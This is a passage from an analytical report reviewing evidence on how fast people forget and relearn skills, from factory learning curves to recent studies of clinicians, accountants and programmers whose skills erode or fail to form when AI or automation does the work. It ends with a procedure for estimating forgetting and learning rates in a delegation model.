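Argote and colleagues could separate forgetting from learning because the shipyards' output rose and fell. If a yard forgets nothing, its productivity depends equally on every ship it has ever built. In their monthly data, recent ships mattered much more than older ones, as expected if yards forget.

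In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) applied the same idea to Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. After Lockheed cut production in the 1970s, each plane took more labour than before, which an ordinary learning curve can't explain. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96 percent of its experience each month, so φ is 0.49.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using better records from the National Archives. He found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had, and concluded that the rate might well be zero. Hidalgo's summary of the dispute, quoted in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts the earlier estimates at 15 to 25 percent a month and Thompson's at 3 to 6 percent.

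The most detailed data are a car plant's records of defects on every car, which Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) analysed in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*. Average defects fell from about 70 per car to 20 in eight weeks, and then slowly to about 10. They estimate that the plant kept 96.5 percent of its experience from one week to the next using weekly data, and 98.5 percent from one working day to the next using daily data. These estimates correspond to forgetting rates of 1.9 and 3.9 per year. However, allowing for forgetting hardly improved the fit of their equations, so these data are weak evidence that the plant forgot anything.

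All these figures describe the loss of *experience*, measured in ships, planes or cars built, and performance falls much more slowly than experience does. Levitt and colleagues found that defects were proportional to experience raised to the power −0.3, so a plant that lost half its experience would have about 23 percent more defects. The rate at which performance fades is φ multiplied by 0.3. The last column of the table gives this rate for all four studies, assuming that ships and aircraft have a similar exponent. Wright's finding that labour per aeroplane fell by a fifth with each doubling of output implies an exponent of 0.32.

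| Study | Experience kept each month | φ for experience | φ for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, ships | 75–85% | 2.0–3.5 | 0.6–1.0 |
| Benkard, aircraft | 96% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Thompson, ships | 94–100% | 0–0.74 | 0–0.22 |
| Levitt and colleagues, cars | 72–86% | 1.9–3.9 | 0.6–1.2 |

Thompson's estimate, multiplied by the exponent, gives a yearly loss of at most a fifth. Putting the shipyards' original rate of 3.45 straight into the baseline law would instead imply that a year of delegation wipes out a skill.

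### What can pass for forgetting

**Turnover.** A firm's average skill falls when experienced people leave and beginners replace them, even if nobody forgets anything. If a firm replaces a third of its staff each year with people who know nothing about the work, its skill will appear to fade at a rate of φ = 0.41.

Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the effects of turnover and fading skill in ambulance companies by following individual paramedics as well as their employers. Both effects were sizable, but turnover accounted for about twice as much of the loss. If the same split held at Lockheed, individual forgetting would account for only a third of its φ for performance, or a rate of 0.05. Aircraft assembly is very different from emergency medicine, so the correction could be larger or smaller, but a modeller who ignores turnover will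 almost certainly set φ too high.

A change in the product can be mistaken for forgetting. Lockheed introduced a new version of the TriStar during the period Benkard studied, and experience with the old version was only partly useful for the new one. A researcher who treated both versions as the same plane would count the extra hours needed to build the new one as forgetting, so Benkard allowed for the difference. The shipyards Thompson studied also built more than one kind of ship, and he controlled for the mix.

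**Shortages and strikes.** Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), two of whom had worked as economists at the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that simpler explanations fit the aircraft data at least as well as forgetting does. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to a model of production costs. They included grounded aircraft because airlines sometimes took spare parts from unfinished planes. The model then closely matched the cost of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 without assuming any organisational forgetting. For the TriStar, they had to use an indirect measure of parts shortages, and the estimated forgetting shrank but did not disappear.

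Strikes also provided a more direct test, because production workers were away while supervisors took their places on the line. At both manufacturers, costs rose slightly around the strike and soon returned to normal. Kleiner and colleagues attribute the rise to individual workers forgetting. If so, the workers relearned quickly, although a strike is a much shorter break than several years of delegation.

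Similar problems affect estimates of learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) found that as output per worker rose at Calship, one of the largest yards, capital equipment increased and quality fell, with more ships developing serious fractures. Some of the apparent gain in skill therefore came from added equipment and lower quality, so a λ estimated from the yard's output would be too high.

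The knowledge may not be in the workers. When the car plant added a second shift, its staff were new to the line and had spent only a week watching the first shift, yet they started with slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift was producing at the time. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were important in discovering improvements, but that most of the resulting knowledge was held in the plant's equipment and procedures rather than by the workers.

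A hospital could also preserve some knowledge in checklists or protocols, but a protocol probably could not capture a radiologist's sense of which faint shadows matter. Estimates from factories are therefore a poor guide to how fast individual judgment fades.

### People who spend time away from their work

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, examined 56,315 heart bypass operations by 188 surgeons in Pennsylvania. Each additional day a surgeon had been away from the operating theatre raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points, or 2.4 percent of the average risk.

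Surgeons may choose easier or harder cases when they return, so Hockenberry and Helmchen also looked at busy surgeons' emergency patients, whose timing was closer to random. For these patients, each day the surgeon had been away raised the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. Hospital costs fell at the same time, which suggests that returning surgeons did less for their patients. Hockenberry and Helmchen think these surgeons were less likely to notice and treat life-threatening complications. If that is right, time away harmed the surgeons' judgment more than their manual skill.

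These results can't be converted into a value of φ. If the risk grew by 2.4 percent a day for a year, it would be more than five thousand times as high, which is impossible when it starts at nearly 3 percent. Even if it rose by only 0.067 percentage points a day, a surgeon returning after a year would lose more than a quarter of her patients. The effect must therefore level off. It probably reflects a part of the skill that fades and returns within days, which has little bearing on whether someone can take work back after five years.

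A study of teachers provides a better estimate for longer gaps. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (2022), Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis studied teachers in Greece, where the system for assigning state school posts made the length of the wait depend partly on chance. Without that element of chance, forgetting would be hard to separate from ability, because people who spend a long time out of work are often less able to begin with. Each additional year a teacher spent without formal employment lowered their students' test scores by 0.05 standard deviations.

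Dinerstein and colleagues used a model of how teachers' skill affects students to convert this into a skill loss of 4.3 percent a year, so φ is 0.044. Some teachers may have given private lessons while they waited, so the true rate for someone who does no teaching may be higher.

The same research shows why λ is harder to estimate than φ. A year of teaching raised skill by 6.8 percent, but λ in the baseline law depends on what share of the remaining gap that closed. λ is about 0.10 if the teachers were at 0.60 of their potential, but about 0.26 if they were at 0.80, because the same improvement closed a larger share of a smaller gap. A researcher would have to follow teachers until they stopped improving to distinguish the two cases.

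Edin and Gustavsson (2008), in *Time Out of Work and Skill Depreciation*, also avoided wages, using a Swedish survey that had tested the same adults twice, several years apart, on how well they could understand and use printed information. A full year out of work was associated with a drop of about five places in a ranking of a hundred people.

For someone in the middle of the ranking, this is a loss of 0.13 standard deviations. φ is then about 0.065 if having no skill means scoring two standard deviations below the middle, and 0.043 if it means scoring three below. The test covered a general ability that people also use at home, which should slow forgetting. But Edin and Gustavsson had no equivalent of the Greek waiting list, so illness or other troubles could have both lowered people's scores and kept them out of work.

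### Pilots and the difference between hands and judgment

Airline pilots are the closest older parallel to people who delegate to AI, because they stay at work and watch while an automatic system does the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off.

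The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of the plane's position without a map display, failed to work out which navigational step came next or didn't recognise that an instrument had failed.

Pilots who reported more mind-wandering while the automation was flying also did worse at these mental tasks. This fits the idea that people can maintain some of their judgment by actively following work they have handed over. In the model's terms, a pilot can have a delegation share near 1 for controlling the plane and a much lower one for keeping track of the flight. But the pilots whose minds wandered more may never have been as good at these tasks.

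Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in only one period, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. Their results rank the two kinds of skill but don't give a φ for either. Hand-flying may also fade more than their small sample suggests. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manually flown landing approach. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots.

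Reviews of laboratory and training studies support the ranking. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People forgot cognitive tasks faster than physical ones, and tasks that required accuracy faster than tasks that required speed. After more than a year without practice, the average person's score had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, to below about 92 percent of the scores at the end of training.

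That sounds close to a total loss, but it may not be. If training had originally raised people's performance by five standard deviations, they would still have 72 percent of what they learned, and φ would be 0.33. If it had raised performance by three, they would have 53 percent, and φ would be 0.63. (Both figures treat the gap as exactly one year. Longer gaps would give lower rates.)

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the larger meta-analysis described earlier, is easier to convert because it reports how long people took to lose half their gains. Those times give a φ of 1.28 for accuracy and 0.64 for speed.

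These rates are ten to thirty times as high as the one for Greek teachers. Most of the difference probably comes from how well people had learned. A volunteer has practised a task for only a few hours, whereas a teacher has studied for years and still uses parts of what she learned in daily life. The medical students who took the eight-hour stitching course fall in between. Their results after a year without practice give a φ of 0.27 for speed and 0.51 for quality.

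Another experiment supports the way the baseline law treats forgetting. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, a 1989 laboratory study, Bailey paid people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then tested them again up to 114 days later. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, not on how quickly they had learned. The law's forgetting term likewise grows with current skill and doesn't contain λ. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who learned quickly will keep their skill longer.

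### How fast people relearn

*Interrupted Work Careers* (Mincer and Ofek, 1982) followed the wages of married American women who left work and later returned. The women earned less on their return than when they had left, and the drop was larger after longer breaks. Their wages then rose unusually fast. Mincer and Ofek inferred that restoring lost skill is easier than building new skill.

Wages can also rebound for other reasons. A woman returning to work after six years away may take the first job she can find and move to a better one a year later, or her new employer may pay her less until it has seen her work. In either case her wages recover faster than her skill. If technology changed while she was away, part of the initial drop reflects the new things she has to learn rather than forgetting. Mincer and Ofek's evidence makes fast relearning plausible but doesn't give a value for λ.

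Tests of physical skill show very fast relearning. Fleishman and Parker (1962), in *Factors in the Retention and Relearning of Perceptual-Motor Skill*, trained people for several weeks to keep a simulated aircraft on target using a radar display, then retested them after gaps of one month to two years. People had lost almost nothing after fourteen months. The small loss after two years disappeared within the first minutes of practice.

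Students in the stitching study regained their lost speed after one attempt of about half an hour. Suppose the original eight-hour course had taken them from no skill to 0.90 of their potential speed. They lost 24 percent of that over the following year, which put them at 0.68. At their original learning rate, they would have needed four hours to get back to 0.90. If the course had taken them only to 0.50, they would have needed two and a half hours to get back to that level. On these assumptions, they relearned five to eight times as fast as they first learned. This estimate is probably too high, because the first test after the gap also served as a warm-up and part of the original course was instruction rather than practice.

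Such results are hard to express as yearly rates because λ depends on how often people practise. The students regained half of their lost quality in a single attempt. If each attempt closed half of the remaining gap, practising once a week would give a λ of 36, and practising once a year would give 0.69. The car plant's defects fell with the number of cars built rather than with time. If 10 defects per car was the best the plant could do, it closed five-sixths of the gap in eight weeks, which gives a λ of about 12, but only because it built so many cars. A modeller should therefore estimate learning per case, then multiply by the number of cases a person would handle in a year.

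There is much less evidence on professional judgment. Grace, Korinek and colleagues (2010), in *Physicians Reentering Clinical Practice*, assessed 62 American doctors who wanted to return after a voluntary break. Doctors who had been away longer tended to perform worse, and most needed further training. The assessment took place at the start of retraining, so it measured what they had lost rather than how fast they relearned it.

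Assuming that people relearn judgment no faster than they first learned it gives a cautious lower limit for λ, about 0.3 for a radiologist. If a six-month retraining programme closed half of the gap, λ would be 1.4. Nobody has shown that such programmes work this well, but 1.4 is a reasonable upper limit if relearning is several times as fast as learning. This range doesn't cover trainees who never had the skill. The figures for teachers suggest that λ for these trainees could be as low as 0.1.

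### Plausible ranges

The studies of surgeons and teachers, the assessment of returning doctors and the tests of pilots' mental tasks measured work that depends heavily on judgment. The Swedish test measured reading and reasoning in general. Fleishman and Parker, and Haslbeck and Hoermann, measured motor control. The stitching study, Bailey's experiment and most of the results in the two meta-analyses concern recently learned procedures. The production studies measured routine manufacturing by whole organisations.

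For experienced judgment, the lower limit for φ in the table comes from the Greek teachers. No study sets the upper limit directly, so the table uses the rate at which the medical students lost speed, on the assumption that experts forget their work more slowly than beginners forget an eight-hour course. Most of the evidence concerns people who stopped work entirely. Someone who delegates but still reads the AI's answers carefully may forget more slowly than the table implies.

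| Kind of skill | φ per year | λ per year when relearning | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced professional judgment | 0.04–0.3 | 0.3–1.4 | One good estimate of φ; λ is largely a guess |
| Recently learned procedures | 0.3–1.3 | Above 10 with weekly practice | Many studies of φ, few of λ |
| Well-practised motor control | 0–0.1 | Above 10 with weekly practice | Consistent on relearning, mixed on loss |
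| Performance of a whole factory | 0–1.2 | About 12 in the car plant, for first-time learning | Detailed data, but turnover and product changes inflate φ |

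## What workplace studies of AI show about skill

People who use AI keep working, unlike most of the people in the older research. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested how well they perform without AI, but a poor result can have several causes.

### Lost skill, unformed skill and reduced effort

A radiologist who does badly without AI may have lost a skill. If so, her results will recover only as fast as she relearns it. With λ between 0.3 and 1.4, the range estimated for professional judgment, she would need 6 to 28 months to regain half of what she lost.

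A trainee may do badly because she never learned the skill, since the AI did the work that would have taught her. She hasn't forgotten anything, so her results can help estimate λ but not φ.

An expert may also do badly because she is making less effort, perhaps because she is used to waiting for the AI to point things out. Her results will recover as soon as she concentrates. If e is her effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, a test without AI measures e × S rather than her skill, S. One test can't distinguish a fall in effort from a fall in skill, but several tests in the weeks after she stops using AI could, because effort can return in a day and skill usually takes longer.

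### A drop in detection at four Polish clinics

In the best-known study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on for some days and off for others.

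In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

If detection is proportional to skill, these doctors kept 79 percent of their skill over a quarter of a year. Read literally as exponential decay, this gives

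φ = −ln(0.224/0.284)/0.25 = 0.95 per year

At that rate, they would have 39 percent of their skill left after one year and less than 1 percent after five. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to rates of 0.23 and 1.85.

The literal reading also assumes that the doctors delegated every examination, but they still did 47 percent without AI. Under the baseline law, a delegation share of 0.53 would require a φ of about 1.8 to produce the same drop. That is six times the upper limit suggested earlier for experienced judgment, and about forty times the rate for Greek teachers who were not teaching at all. It is also faster than the rate at which volunteers lose accuracy on tasks they have just learned.

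Doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget that quickly, especially since they still steered the camera and watched the screen on days with AI. Lost skill may explain some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The clinics' data did not include how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped show whether effort fell.

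Both the patients and the workload changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that the extra workload could have caused the drop.

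Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the AI was introduced. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

The results on days with AI also suggest that something else had changed. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on those days, a lower rate than before they had AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Doctors who had got used to waiting for the AI's marks should do worse only when the marks are missing. Different patients or hurried examinations could lower detection both with and without AI.

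Chance may explain part of the drop. Two of the clinics started with high detection rates, 29.4 and 39.7 percent, which fell by 8.4 and 12.1 points. The rates at the other two started at about 22 percent and fell less. Clinics that do unusually well in one quarter tend to do less well in the next, whether or not they adopt AI. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The fall for the fourteen men was small enough to be due to chance.

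The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. These are the adenomas most likely to become cancer, so the doctors seem to have missed mainly less dangerous growths. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors who use AI may shift their attention from watching every frame to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation and think it harmful only if institutions fail to maintain the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data can't show whether this shift happened.

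*The Capability Transfer* treats the Polish result as a direct measurement of AI displacing practice, though Budzyń and colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to the letters. The study is a reason to think that results without AI can worsen within months, but it doesn't provide a usable value for φ.

### Looking for the same drop in Norway and Japan

The closest thing to a replication of the Polish study is a Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table compares the two studies. The Polish figures count patients with at least one adenoma, and the Norwegian figures count patients with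 at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths while using AI. Their rate stayed above its starting level afterwards, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctors had done the examinations. The three doctors who had started with the lowest rates did few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results barely changed overall, with three doing better at the end than at the beginning and three doing worse.

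Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This could explain why only the Polish study found a drop. The drop may therefore fade once people stop using AI. If it fades within weeks, it was probably caused by reduced effort, because even at a λ of 1.4, half of any lost skill would still be missing after six months.

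The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out lost skill, however. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. It also left out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which may include many of those that the Polish doctors missed. And the experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

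A longer study also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) report installing AI in half of the examination rooms at a single centre and following its endoscopists from 2021 to 2023. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 similar ones done without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least a quarter of their patients before the AI arrived kept improving in the rooms without AI. The other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms.

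These doctors gained experience over the three years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The study had no comparison group that never used AI, so we can't tell whether they would have improved faster without it. Even so, the study is some evidence that experienced people who do about half their cases unaided can keep their skill for several years. It provides no information about people who delegate nearly everything.

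### Cancer specialists and accountants

The effects of long-term AI use are easier to study through interviews than through test scores. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed 42 staff for a year at a North American hospital system that had introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and the staff review and adjust it. They finished plans 15 percent faster and reported more confidence, and the plans improved on a standard measure of dose.

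After a few months, some began to worry. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust" and report that it developed into a loss of manual planning skill. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked, so it can't be used to calculate a forgetting rate. Approving plans too quickly is also a change in effort, at least at first.

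The study is more informative about the delegation share for checking, which rises as specialists approve more of the AI's drafts with little scrutiny. The hospital's speed and quality figures would not have revealed this. During the year, the researchers added a display of who had made earlier treatment decisions and why, so the study doesn't show what would have happened without it.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77 percent of American physicians and 70 percent of nurses were worried about losing skill. But people are poor judges of their own skill when they rarely use it, and they could overestimate or underestimate it.

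In the accounting case, the staff did have to use their skills again. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a Finnish IT services company with nearly 1,000 employees. For over a decade, specialised software had handled its fixed-asset accounting, such as working out how much value equipment loses each year. The software was conventional automation rather than AI. In 2015 the company replaced it, along with its main accounting system, with a general package that did not automate this work by default. The accountants then had to do the calculations themselves, usually in a spreadsheet.

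The accountants had forgotten parts of the work and thought they were likely to make mistakes. This matters because a person can be legally responsible for errors in tax reports. Nobody had noticed the loss of skill while the software was running. The company dropped the software for reasons other than rebuilding the accountants' skill, and the staff involved were unhappy about the change. The case therefore resembles the earlier example in which withdrawing an AI forces people to relearn, rather than one in which people choose to take work back.

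The evidence comes from 18 interviews, which began in November 2016. In the first round, only three interviewees mentioned the old software, and only two of those worked directly on fixed assets. No one had tested the accountants before the company automated the work, and interviews can't show how fast they relearned it. The case makes it plausible that office workers lose practical knowledge over ten years of automation, but it gives no value for φ or λ.

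*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) proposes how reduced effort could turn into lost skill. As people rely more on automation, they become complacent, pay less attention to what the system is doing, stop maintaining their own competence and assess its output less carefully, until their skill erodes. If this is right, a drop in effort like the one suspected in Poland is a warning even if it is easy to reverse at first, because a doctor who stops looking carefully also stops practising that skill.

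### Programmers who didn't learn the library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report the clearest experiment on skills that never form. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask for help from an AI assistant, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio, without AI.

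The programmers with AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to eleven minutes composing questions for the AI.

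Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers with AI into six styles of use.

| What they used the AI for | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| A few questions at first, then writing all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Finding and fixing errors, again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
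| Writing code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Answering questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

People who let the AI write the code and then asked questions about it did better than the average programmer without AI. A modeller who measures the delegation share by counting AI-written code could barely distinguish them from those who handed over everything and scored 39 percent.

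These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working. The programmers who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, in which case they would have scored well however they worked. Only the 17-point gap between the two halves comes from a randomized comparison.

That gap is evidence about first-time learning. If someone who knew nothing about the library would score zero, the programmers with AI learned about 63 percent as fast as those without it. If general programming experience alone would earn 39 percent on the quiz, which is what those who handed over all the work scored, the figure falls to about a third. Both estimates come from a quiz taken right after about half an hour of learning, so the study can't show whether the gap would last.

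Shen and Tamkin's study also shows how hard it is to measure unaided skill. In an early pilot, 35 percent of the people asked not to use AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings reduced this only to about 25 percent in the next pilot. Shen and Tamkin eventually switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people complied. An employer who tests staff at their own desks could easily overestimate what they can do without AI.

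Other experiments have found that good results with AI can disappear when people lose access to it. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues in which AI helped consultants without technical training do data science, but the consultants could no longer do as well without it. The AI had supplied the skill, so their decline shouldn't be used to estimate forgetting.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 people who practised competitive programming on the website Codeforces between 2018 and 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate that AI is replacing practice. People who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, except those who had been on teams for the two main international contests. Among newer users who reached the university contest, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted most towards the pattern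 tended to do better.

The most likely explanation is selection. People who use AI to avoid practice rarely qualify for these contests, so those who qualify are mostly people who use it to practise more. The same could happen in any profession with a demanding entrance test. A study of the people who passed would then make AI look harmless or helpful, because it would leave out the people AI had held back.

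### When AI teaches the people who use it

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) summarises a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live conversations, and agents with access to it resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most. When the assistant was temporarily unavailable, agents who had been using it kept some of their gains. Less experienced agents who used it also began to communicate more like the best agents.

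This is the best workplace evidence for the term that pulls skill towards the AI's quality when people read its answers. The strength of that pull, b, must have been above zero for these agents. The pattern also fits the equation, in which people furthest below the AI improve most. The agents could edit each suggestion before sending it and then saw how the customer reacted, so they still got practice and feedback. A radiologist who never sees the scans that the AI passes as normal gets no practice or feedback from them.

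The outages show that agents remembered what they had learned, but they were too short to show how much agents would remember after a year without the assistant. The evidence also comes from one company and from work in which a good reply is fairly easy to copy.

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people practised writing job application letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples. They made less effort while practising, but later wrote better letters on their own than people who had received personal feedback from human editors.

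The design of an AI tool can matter as much as whether people use it. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students ordinary practice, a chatbot that would supply answers, or an AI tutor that made them work through the problem. Tsipursky reports that practice scores rose by 48 percent with the chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17 percent below the ordinary-practice group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. The students were not workers, so the effects may differ in size in a job. But an employer who judged the two tools only by how well people performed while using them would have approved both.

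Kewenig and colleagues tested a similar idea on 297 knowledge workers, who wrote two business documents with AI. For the first document, the AI prompted half of them to state their goals and divide up the task before it produced a draft. That half wrote a better first document than the others, and also a better second document, without the prompts. Three days later, they also remembered more of what they had written about.

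Everyone still had AI for the second document, so the experiment shows that people got better at directing AI, but not that they got better at writing without it. In the report's terms, they practised deciding what matters while the AI produced the text. They also rated the AI with prompts as less helpful and more demanding, although their work was better. Workers who choose the tools that feel most helpful may therefore learn the least from them.

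### Measurements that are still missing

**Long follow-up.** Three months is far too short to measure forgetting at the rates that older research suggests. Suppose endoscopists who initially find adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients delegate every case, and forget at the Greek teachers' rate of 0.044 a year. After three months, their unaided rate would be 28.1 percent. A study would need about 330,000 test examinations in each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting so small a drop. After five years, the rate would be 22.8 percent, and about 950 examinations in each period would be enough. (Both figures ignore the fact that one doctor's results tend to be alike, which would raise the numbers somewhat.)

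None of these studies measured people's unaided skill before and after several years of delegating nearly everything to AI. The Japanese study lasted three years, but its doctors still practised a lot without AI. The accountants had relied on automation for more than ten years, but nobody had tested them beforehand. By the time a study does make this measurement, the AI will have changed. Shen and Tamkin gave programmers a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, and they expect people to learn even less when using AI agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

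The Norwegian trial measured doctors' results before, during and after their use of AI, but it reports only overall rates for the period after the AI was removed. Monthly results for that period would have shown whether any doctors started low and then recovered, and how fast. Without such a series from people who have clearly lost skill, we have no direct estimate of the relearning rate for AI users.

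In most workplaces people decide how much to use AI, and those who use it most may be the least skilled or the busiest. The Polish clinics assigned AI by date, which makes days with and without it comparable but gives every doctor much the same exposure. To estimate φ, a researcher would have to randomly assign doctors to use AI on different shares of their days, say none, half and nine-tenths, and then test them all without it. Using three levels would also test the baseline law's assumption that forgetting increases in proportion to the share delegated. If a few unaided cases a week are enough to prevent forgetting, the doctors who used AI half the time would do as well as those who never used it.

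Researchers can also influence the share of work people delegate to AI without dictating it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked for help did worse in a final round without AI, but they may have been struggling already. Comparing everyone who was offered cheap help with everyone who was offered expensive help would avoid that problem. A company could similarly give randomly chosen teams different allowances of AI use.

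## Putting the estimates into the model and testing it

A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists would ever go back to reading scans themselves after delegating them to AI can take rates of forgetting and relearning from older research or estimate them from its own cases. Its own cases are the better source because these rates vary so much between kinds of work. Huang and Vishnoi outline a procedure for the model in which reliance follows results, and most of it also works for the switching line.

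### The procedure in order

The modeller divides time into equal periods, such as quarters, in which each person handles many similar cases.

1. Give each person *probe tasks*, which are randomly chosen cases that she does without AI. Score each one by its loss, from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst possible one. With squared errors, an average loss of L corresponds to a skill of S = 1 − √L.
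2. Run the AI on the same cases and score it in the same way. Its average loss gives A by the same formula.
3. Record the share of her ordinary cases that she leaves to the AI in each period. This is d.
4. Find the rates that best reproduce the changes in S and d from one period to the next.
5. Compare her skill and delegation share with the boundary that those rates imply.

The second step assumes that the AI's output doesn't depend on who uses it. If it does depend on the user, the modeller has to score the AI's work with users of different skill levels. As a rough test of the assumption, Caosun and Aral suggest checking whether experienced workers use the AI more than juniors do on the same task.

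Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the fit with invented data for four periods of 50 cases each. The table's last column shows the value of Δ (the forgetting rate divided by the learning rate) that would exactly produce the change to the next period.

| Period | Share delegated (d) | Average unaided loss | Skill (S) | Δ implied by the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.0900 | 0.70 | 2.39 |
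| 2 | 0.24 | 0.1024 | 0.68 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.1296 | 0.64 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.1600 | 0.60 | |

After the first period, practice alone should have raised her skill by 0.050. Her skill fell by 0.020 instead, so forgetting must have removed 0.070. If she forgot as fast as she learned, forgetting would have removed only 0.029, so Δ is about 2.4. A least-squares fit to all three changes gives 2.38, and a similar fit to the changes in delegation gives a κ of about 4.6.

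The AI's average loss in the example is 0.04, so its quality is 0.80. The saddle then lies at a skill of 0.80 and a delegation share of about 0.096. The boundary slopes upwards, so the delegation limit for someone with a skill of 0.70 is lower. She delegates 20 percent of her cases in the first period, which puts her in the low-skill basin from the start. Her skill later falls, but this doesn't confirm the model, because the fit used those same results.

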